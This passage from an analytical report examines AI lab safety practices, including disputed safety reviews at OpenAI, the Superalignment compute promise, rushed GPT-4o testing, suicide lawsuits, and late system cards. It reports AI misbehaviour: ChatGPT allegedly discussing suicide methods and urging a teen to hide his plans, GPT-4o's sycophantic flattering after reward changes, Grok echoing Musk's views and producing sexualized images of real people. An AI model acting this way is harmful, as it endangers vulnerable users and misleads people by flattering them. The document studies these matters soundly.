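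The earlier dispute is about a test in India in late 2022, when Microsoft tried an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing before the safety board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about the test in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that it had mixed results from an early version into Bing for a small number of users without the board's prior review, and said that approval came later. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing review from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

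Microsoft, which wanted to take search users from Google, went ahead without review. OpenAI did not enforce the rule or tell its directors. Commercial rivalry is a plausible motive for Microsoft, but none of these accounts includes a message in which anyone gave Google as the reason for skipping the review.

The other dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway, but this is a machine-written summary and so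 a weak source. Hagey had already reported that the company's top lawyer contradicted what Altman told Murati. Murati's account therefore predates the trial, but Hagey's version may also come from Murati or her records, in which case the two are not independent sources.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, also testified about his honesty. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she linked the false legal clearance to GPT-4 Turbo's launch "in India". This account probably confuses the two disputes, since the Indian tests took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

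Musk's lawyers went further than Murati did. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyers still had to prove that there was no review. If Murati did send the model through safety review, they were wrong, and the review happened because one executive checked a claim she could have taken on trust.

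A review is also only as good as its methods. In a deposition that The Verge covered live (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping a slapdash review in 2022 may have made little difference to safety, and passing one wasn't much reassurance.

The board often lacked information. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four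 of his children, so Toner's account is more useful.

### OpenAI's answer, and what the testimony is worth

Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, as a witness. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that, in his experience, it had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience as a director covered OpenAI's later conduct, including the delays his committee requested, but not what happened in 2022 and 2023.

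He gave the jury the examples of training models to answer properly and monitoring their use after release. In KTVU's account, he listed teams for guardrails, preparedness, model policy and investigations, but not long-term alignment. The reporter may have missed part of his answer, but the list is consistent with the company's safety staff having moved toward protecting products already in use.

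Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on preparing for very advanced AI, is in some ways the most credible witness for Musk's side, because she said things that didn't help him. She testified that the model in the Indian tests posed no large risk, so the episode was more a breach of procedure than a near miss. Still, a lab that skips the procedure for a low-risk model will find it easier to skip it for the next one. She also thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. And in 2023 she had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return, because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less.

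Murati has a competing interest as co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. But she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she told the court that his firing put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", which a witness trying to damage him would probably have left out.

Musk had much to gain from the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* summarizes OpenAI's position that the suit was mainly meant to undermine a top competitor of xAI. In an earlier court filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk had quit after its other founders refused to give him control or let Tesla absorb the organization. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer suggested at trial that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Under questioning,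 Musk conceded that xAI, as a for-profit company, carries the same kind of safety risk.

One piece of testimony deals directly with racing, and it counts against Musk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk told staff in 2018, as he left to build AI at Tesla, that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most. Brockman said Musk reasoned that there was no point in the sheep making safety rules if the wolves didn't. Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI that Musk's lawyer put at $30 billion. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who also holds a large stake, gave a similar account of the meeting.

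On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jury therefore didn't decide whether Altman had misled anyone about the safety board, and its verdict neither confirms nor refutes what Murati and McCauley said. The judge had also told the parties that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

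### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, to do research that, unlike the safety board's work, was not tied to individual launches. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, headed the team. OpenAI gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

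In CSET's terms, the public promise tied OpenAI's hands, but outsiders couldn't see how the company divided up its chips, so they couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

The wording was also ambiguous. If OpenAI meant a standing share of the machines it had in July 2023, and its total computing power then doubled every year (an assumed rate for illustration), the team's share would have shrunk from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. If it meant a fixed budget of chip time to be used over the four years, an even spread would have given the team 5% of the secured total each year, but OpenAI could have put off most of it until 2027 without formally breaking its promise.

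In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. On May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model it had tested for far less time than GPT-4, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He had voted to fire Altman and then regretted it. Leike also resigned, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and distributed its work among other research groups.

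On May 17, Leike publicly explained why he had left. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment and the effects of AI on society, much of which is work that customers never see. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but criticizing OpenAI was against his interest in one respect, because its exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they disparaged the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced these terms, and the company withdrew them after Vox reported on the agreements.

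TechCrunch reported the same week, citing a source on the team, that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* later published a fuller account based on about half a dozen people, who said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using the promised 20%. All these sources were anonymous, and people who have just lost a dispute over resources tend to remember refusals more than approvals. But their accounts agree with the statement Leike made under his own name.

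OpenAI's leaders didn't deny Leike's criticism in their first replies. Altman wrote that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer joint post, he and Brockman pointed to the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely and said they would accept later release dates if a model had not met their safety bar. They gave no figures for the long-term safety team's computing power. On August 1, 2024, Altman restated the promise as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

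This differs from the promise outsiders read in July 2023. A company-wide safety effort can include refusal training and the classifiers that screen ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI needs to run its products. OpenAI could meet the new target in full while devoting very little to controlling future systems. The redefinition may matter more than the shortfall itself to the question of visible and hidden work, because it removed the only public numerical commitment to the hidden work of controlling future systems.

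Campbell's team, which studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for very advanced AI, closed later in 2024. About half its members left the company. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony says that her team and Superalignment both ended in late 2024, but Superalignment had closed in May.

### Rivals or customers

A company with no competitors might also have left the team short of computing power. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI didn't have enough chips to meet demand, so in mid-November 2023, a week after announcing GPT-4 Turbo, it stopped taking new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT for about a month. Chips running a long-term experiment can't serve customers at the same time, and a monopolist with a waiting list would face the same constraint. Campbell described the change as a research organization turning toward products, and in the published accounts of her testimony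 she didn't blame any particular rival.

Rivals' launches could have made the team's situation worse. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and its largest version matched or beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Leike wrote in May that his team had been sailing against the wind for "the past few months", which would be consistent with pressure from that release. But those months followed the failed attempt to remove Altman, after which Sutskever, the team's most powerful sponsor, largely disappeared from the office. That could also explain the team's difficulties, since a research group in any industry can expect a smaller budget after its sponsor loses a struggle with the chief executive.

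Product growth and the loss of Sutskever's protection together seem enough to explain the shortfall. Competition may still have contributed, since customers who can't get into ChatGPT can subscribe to something else, but that is a reason to serve customers at all times, not only when a rival is about to launch. Showing that release competition diverted chips from the team would require the dates of the team's requests, the answers, and the projects that got the chips instead. Competition would be the likelier cause if refusals clustered before the releases of Claude 3 or Google's Gemini models, and customer demand would be if they came at a steady rate from the summer of 2023.

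## GPT-4o and the user protections that came later

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and could take in speech and images as well as text. Within two months, staff told reporters that OpenAI had rushed the tests for catastrophic risks. Families later sued the company over deaths that followed long conversations with the model, and their lawyers attribute those deaths to the hurried launch. The rushed tests had little to do with how a chatbot treats a lonely or suicidal person, which weakens the lawyers' argument.

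### One week for catastrophic risks

The main account is a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. According to three people familiar with the matter, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the May launch date that leaders had set. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers then completed the tests in a single week. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

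The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. A member of the preparedness team, which runs these tests, told the *Post* that he had expected the time problem. In April, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. OpenAI could therefore plan a party for May whatever the tests found. But the arrangement also shows that the date was firm, because a bad result would have changed which model launched but not the launch date.

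OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The preparedness team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. Its representative said one week was enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to do it again. These statements are compatible because the team apparently ran the tests it had planned, but had little time to investigate a surprising result. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the scores.

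OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a much longer testing period. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June. Ten started with an early checkpoint, 30 tested a version with the first safety measures, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. In the final phase, they spoke to the model through the iPhone app, as customers would.

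Both accounts can be true because they describe different tests. In May OpenAI released GPT-4o for text and images but held back its new voice mode, which first reached a small group of subscribers at the end of July. The red teamers focused on voice, so they could continue until late June without delaying the text launch. The catastrophic-risk tests mostly concerned text. OpenAI wrote that it ran them throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch", and the compressed week of testing was probably that sweep. METR and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, did their work only after the text launch. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, which was 87 days after customers got the model.

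The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats the voice delay as another sign of haste, since many users had expected the feature immediately, but the delay could equally reflect caution. In testing, the model had occasionally imitated the user's own voice, the kind of failure that goes viral, and OpenAI built a classifier to cut off such replies. The feature with the most visible failures got almost four months of red teaming, while the tests for catastrophic risks in text got a hurried final week. That is what we would expect from signaling. But voice was also where the new risks were, and OpenAI said it had found none in text and images beyond those it knew from GPT-4.

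The hurried tests don't seem to have missed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy, and barely medium for persuasion. METR later found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, and Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. In the one conflicting account, Deepa Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that safety staff had nine days for testing, and that an analysis after launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. That finding is hard to reconcile with the published medium rating, because OpenAI's framework permitted release at that level.

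### What the Raine case adds

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and urged him to hide his plans from his family. They also make several claims about OpenAI's decisions, some much better supported than others.

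| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI timed the launch to beat Google | Anonymous sources and the calendar | Probable |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more testing time | The family's allegation | Unproven |
| OpenAI changed its written self-harm guidance on May 8, 2024 | OpenAI's own documents | Established |
| It made the change to keep users engaged | The family's inference | Unproven |
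| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's statement of August 26, 2025 | Established |
| ChatGPT caused Adam's death | The chat transcripts | OpenAI denies it |

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the date to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day. The *Post* had reported that leaders set the date, but not why. Seetharaman's sources said executives wanted to take attention away from Google's conference. Google had announced the conference date in March, so OpenAI had two months to plan around it. If OpenAI had picked one of the 65 weekdays from April to June at random, the chance of landing within a day of the conference would have been about 5%. So competition very likely influenced the launch day. Nobody has published evidence of how far the date moved, or that Altman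 personally refused a request for more time.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous product to win the AI race. Other plaintiffs have since adopted the argument. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a 34-year-old who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, repeats the allegation about Altman and the quotation about the party. This repetition doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, because the lawsuits seem to draw on the same reporting. The lawyers have also exaggerated that reporting. The *Post* described one week for the catastrophic-risk tests, while both complaints describe "months" of safety testing or evaluation compressed into a week, which is hard to reconcile with the red teaming.

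The change to the self-harm guidance is easier to check. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse certain inappropriate content, including self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to Edelson PC, the spec told the model to give distressed users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, says that through these changes OpenAI twice dismantled its suicide safeguards to increase engagement.

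That overstates the first change. The 2022 rule defined self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which clearly covered a request for pro-suicide writing but less clearly covered a teenager saying he feels hopeless. The 2024 Model Spec still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and Edelson PC acknowledges that it called for crisis resources. A flat refusal can also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, which is a respectable reason for the change. And OpenAI wrote in that first Model Spec that it had not yet used the document in its current form, so publication five days before the launch doesn't show that the text shaped GPT-4o. The February 2025 change is more worrying, because a rule about *imminent* harm fits badly with a crisis that builds over months.

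On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. Edelson PC had found relevant figures in the system card for GPT-5, published earlier that month. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in OpenAI's single-prompt tests, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several turns of conversation. The prompts in the two tests probably also differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, OpenAI had sold GPT-4o as a conversational model and apparently relied largely on single-prompt tests.

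This gap matters more to the Raine case than the rushed week of testing does. The catastrophic-risk tests covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, so another month of them would have revealed nothing about how the model responded to a suicidal user. OpenAI did have a relevant warning from other tests. In the GPT-4o system card, it described early testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and said it intended to study emotional reliance further. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT a month after that card came out. A later launch might have given OpenAI time to turn the warning into a test, but it hadn't done so in the eleven months between the launch and his death.

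### OpenAI's defense and the state of the cases

OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its lawyers say the chatbot pointed him to support more than 100 times and that he deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that they also cite terms of use that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

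If ChatGPT did make 100 referrals, it did not simply ignore the danger, but it seems to have repeatedly detected a problem and done nothing beyond making referrals. Arshad reports the family's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. This hidden safety measure worked at least partly, but OpenAI had not connected it to anything that would have alerted a parent or ended the conversation.

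Seven more plaintiffs sued in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with 11 others (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Eight of the 12 cases had been in the original motion. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts five wrongful-death claims among those eight, two of them over the deaths of minors. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because it paused their case, the oldest of the original eight, until the courts assigned a trial judge.

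The coordinated cases were still pending in October 2026. Tech Justice Law filed three more suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected all three to join the coordinated cases. OpenAI also failed to stop a separate suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Before a trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers will presumably demand the messages that would show why OpenAI chose May 13 and who objected.

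### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic, or prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. The update can't have contributed to his death, although lawyers and commentators sometimes connect the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, gives an unusually frank account of how the company reviewed the model's behavior at the time.

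OpenAI combines several reward signals to score each answer during reinforcement learning. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding a measured goal crowds out unmeasured ones.

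The update scored well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had been researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, while the sycophancy problem involved ordinary ones. Managers approved the update based on the good test and trial results, despite the testers' unease.

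The rollout ran from April 24 to 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, including by validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

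In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes with their known limitations. Three months later it reported that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. The test was OpenAI's own, but the report suggests that the company kept its promise to measure sycophancy.

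OpenAI mentioned no rival and no deadline in either explanation. The company may have wanted a more likable model because users could switch to Gemini or Claude, but a monopolist selling subscriptions would want one too. After users posted screenshots across social media, OpenAI fixed the problem within days, before anyone had sued over it.

### When the protections for users arrived

OpenAI introduced most of its protections for teenagers and distressed users in the six months after August 2025. The table lists each one alongside legal and political events and a rival launch from around the same time.

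| Date | What OpenAI did | Legal or political event | Rival launch nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | Added reminders to take a break; said it was working on better detection of distress | Raine suit 22 days later | Claude Opus 4.1, next day |
| August 26, 2025 | Promised parental controls and stronger safeguards in long chats | Raine suit, same day | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, same day |
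| September 16, 2025 | Announced plans for age prediction | Senate hearing on chatbot harms, same day | xAI's Grok 4 Fast, 3 days later |
| September 29, 2025 | Launched parental controls | 34 days after the Raine suit | Claude Sonnet 4.5, same day |
| October 27, 2025 | Reported retraining its default model to handle distress better | 14 days after California's governor signed a companion-chatbot law | Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 days earlier |
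| January 20, 2026 | Began rolling out age prediction | 19 days after that law took effect | Claude Opus 4.6, 16 days later |

Parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Age prediction uses someone's behavior and account details to estimate whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if so. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age.

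Rival launches do not explain the timing of these protections well. Two protections share a date with a rival launch, but such coincidences are common. OpenAI had said on September 2, before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, that parental controls would arrive within a month. It is also not obvious why a rival's coding model would prompt OpenAI to add controls for parents.

Legal and political events fit the timing much better. OpenAI published its plan for age prediction on September 16, the same day that Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified at the Senate hearing. Five days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots and children. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade outlet, described the parental controls and distress alerts as coming "in the wake of the suit". Edelson PC also points out that ChatGPT would refuse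 to reproduce copyrighted text but would continue conversations about self-harm. When OpenAI wrote the rules for these cases, publishers were already suing it over copyright, but nobody had yet sued it over a suicide.

The lawsuit can't explain everything. OpenAI announced on August 4, three weeks before the Raines filed, that it was working on detecting distress, and on the day of the suit it told a reporter that such tools were in development, according to Fortune (2025). Building an age-prediction system also takes time, which may account for the four months between its announcement and release. Liability can also discourage quick fixes. OpenAI went ahead even though a 1974 decision by California's supreme court lets plaintiffs claiming strict product liability use later safety improvements as evidence that a safer design was possible.

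Evidence of harm had been building for much longer. OpenAI had noted signs of attachment in August 2024. Two months later, a mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial of nearly 1,000 people in which heavier daily users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. If this evidence had determined the timing, parental controls would probably have arrived by the spring of 2025. They came five weeks after a lawsuit that also put the evidence of harm on the front pages. OpenAI had responded to its own warnings with a research program, but it acted within days or weeks when outsiders could see the harm.

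Liability and public scrutiny together therefore fit the dates best, with evidence of harm influencing what OpenAI built. I can't separate the two, because a wrongful-death suit with published chat logs brings both at once. Competition may have worked against the protections, since visible protections that please parents and officials can annoy users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, users complained so loudly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In October Altman said that the new restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI would relax them for adults.

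### Do the protections work?

Most of the favorable evidence comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 it reported that its retrained model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version of GPT-5 it had released in August. Mental health clinicians found 52% fewer unacceptable answers on these topics from the retrained model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers is uncertain. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week, so even a small failure rate would affect thousands.

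In an early outside test, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the parental controls in minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. Age prediction partly addresses this, since it doesn't depend on the teenager staying logged in to a linked account, but it needs some history to judge from. None of these results shows whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar users with and without the protections, using data that OpenAI holds.

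### Grok's image limits

xAI's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 followed legal pressure even more closely. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. It posted the results publicly, so anyone could see that the safeguards were failing. On January 9 X restricted the feature on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced another, X said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing.

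The harm had been obvious for about two weeks by then, and xAI's first response, the paywall, reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool without changing what it could do. xAI added the technical limits after governments threatened to fine X or block Grok. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its sycophantic update within four days without any regulator's involvement. X's public posts became cleaner after the new limits, but Reuters reporters who tested Grok found that it still produced sexualized images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

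## System cards that came late or not at all

GPT-4o's system card came 87 days after its launch. Over the next two years, OpenAI, Google and xAI all launched products whose cards came weeks later or not at all. These delays are easy to measure because both dates are usually public, but they are harder to interpret because the work a card describes is mostly hidden. A reporter can see on launch day that a model has no card, but can't tell whether the company ran the tests a card would describe.

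In 2025, companies often published their system cards late. We would expect a company that protects whatever outsiders notice to publish its cards on time and save time on the tests instead.

### Seven launches

The table's last column gives the nearest major launch by another of the four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). It leaves out miniature models, and what counts as major is a judgment call.

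| Product | Released | Card published | Gap | Company's explanation | Nearest rival launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 25, 2025 | 23 days | Testing came before launch | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 3 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" release; testing done, card to follow | GPT-4o's image generator, same day |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None | No card | Not a frontier model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 days later |
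| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Aug 20, 2025 | 42 days | No reply to reporters | ChatGPT agent, 8 days later |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | None of its own | No card | None specific; OpenAI had said an earlier Pro version shared its base model | Google's new Deep Research agent, same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Feb 12, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days, if it ran on that model | Ran on Gemini 3 Pro, already tested | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 days later |
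| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | None of its own | No card | As for GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 days earlier |

Deep Research is an agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published its system card 23 days later, on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

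For comparison, these eight launches had a card on the first day:

| Model | Released | Nearest rival launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 days earlier |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, next day |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days earlier |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Grok 4.1, 1 day earlier |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dec 11, 2025 | Google's new Deep Research agent, same day |
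| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 days earlier |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mar 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 days earlier |

The median gap to a rival launch is 3 days in the first group and 1.5 days in the second. If close rival launches caused late cards, the first group should have had the shorter gap. Neither group is a random sample, so this is only a rough check.

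Pairs of launches by the same company are more informative. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and o3 with one, two days apart. It released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same day, but only Thinking had a card. OpenAI faced the same rivals within each pair, and the difference was whether it regarded the product as a new frontier model. Competition could still tempt a company to classify a product as non-frontier to avoid publishing a card, but this can't be determined from launch dates.

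### A late card is not a late test

In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) report that Google told them on April 2, 2025, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been tested before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one. Sandra Wachter, a researcher at Oxford, told them that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison assumes that the safety work came after the launch, which Google denied.

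xAI gave less information. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, received no answer about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but the questions were fair.

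Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. They also found that, when asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. A system card might not have mentioned either problem, but outsiders would have learned from it whether anyone had looked for that kind of behavior.

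A late system card may not show when the testing happened. In 42 days a company could run tests, fix the problems it finds and describe the result, and cards often don't date individual tests. A card published promptly doesn't guarantee that the testing was unhurried either.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet such basic commitments were clearly releasing models too quickly. Haste could explain a delay of a few days, since staff who have just finished testing still have to write up the results. It is a weaker explanation for a three-week delay, which continues well after the launch and suggests that the company doesn't consider the card urgent.

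### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it had not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental and meant to collect feedback before general availability. Limited trials are a good way to find problems, and a company may not want to write a long report on a model that will change within weeks. But Google opened the model to users of its free app within days of launch, so calling it "experimental" did not reduce the number of people who could misuse it.

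*Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* reports that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would get no separate system card because it "is not a frontier model". This argument is stronger if the purpose of a card is to warn about new dangers. GPT-4.1 beat some existing models at programming but was weaker overall than o3, which launched two days later with a card. OpenAI posted standard safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page a month after launch, when it added the model to ChatGPT. But developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 since April, and even a model that isn't the most capable can give harmful answers to their customers.

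### The same model with more computing power

The third defense is that the product runs on a model the company has already tested. Google used it for the February 2026 update of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computing power on each question. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes an exchange with Google about the update. Gallagher writes about work by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

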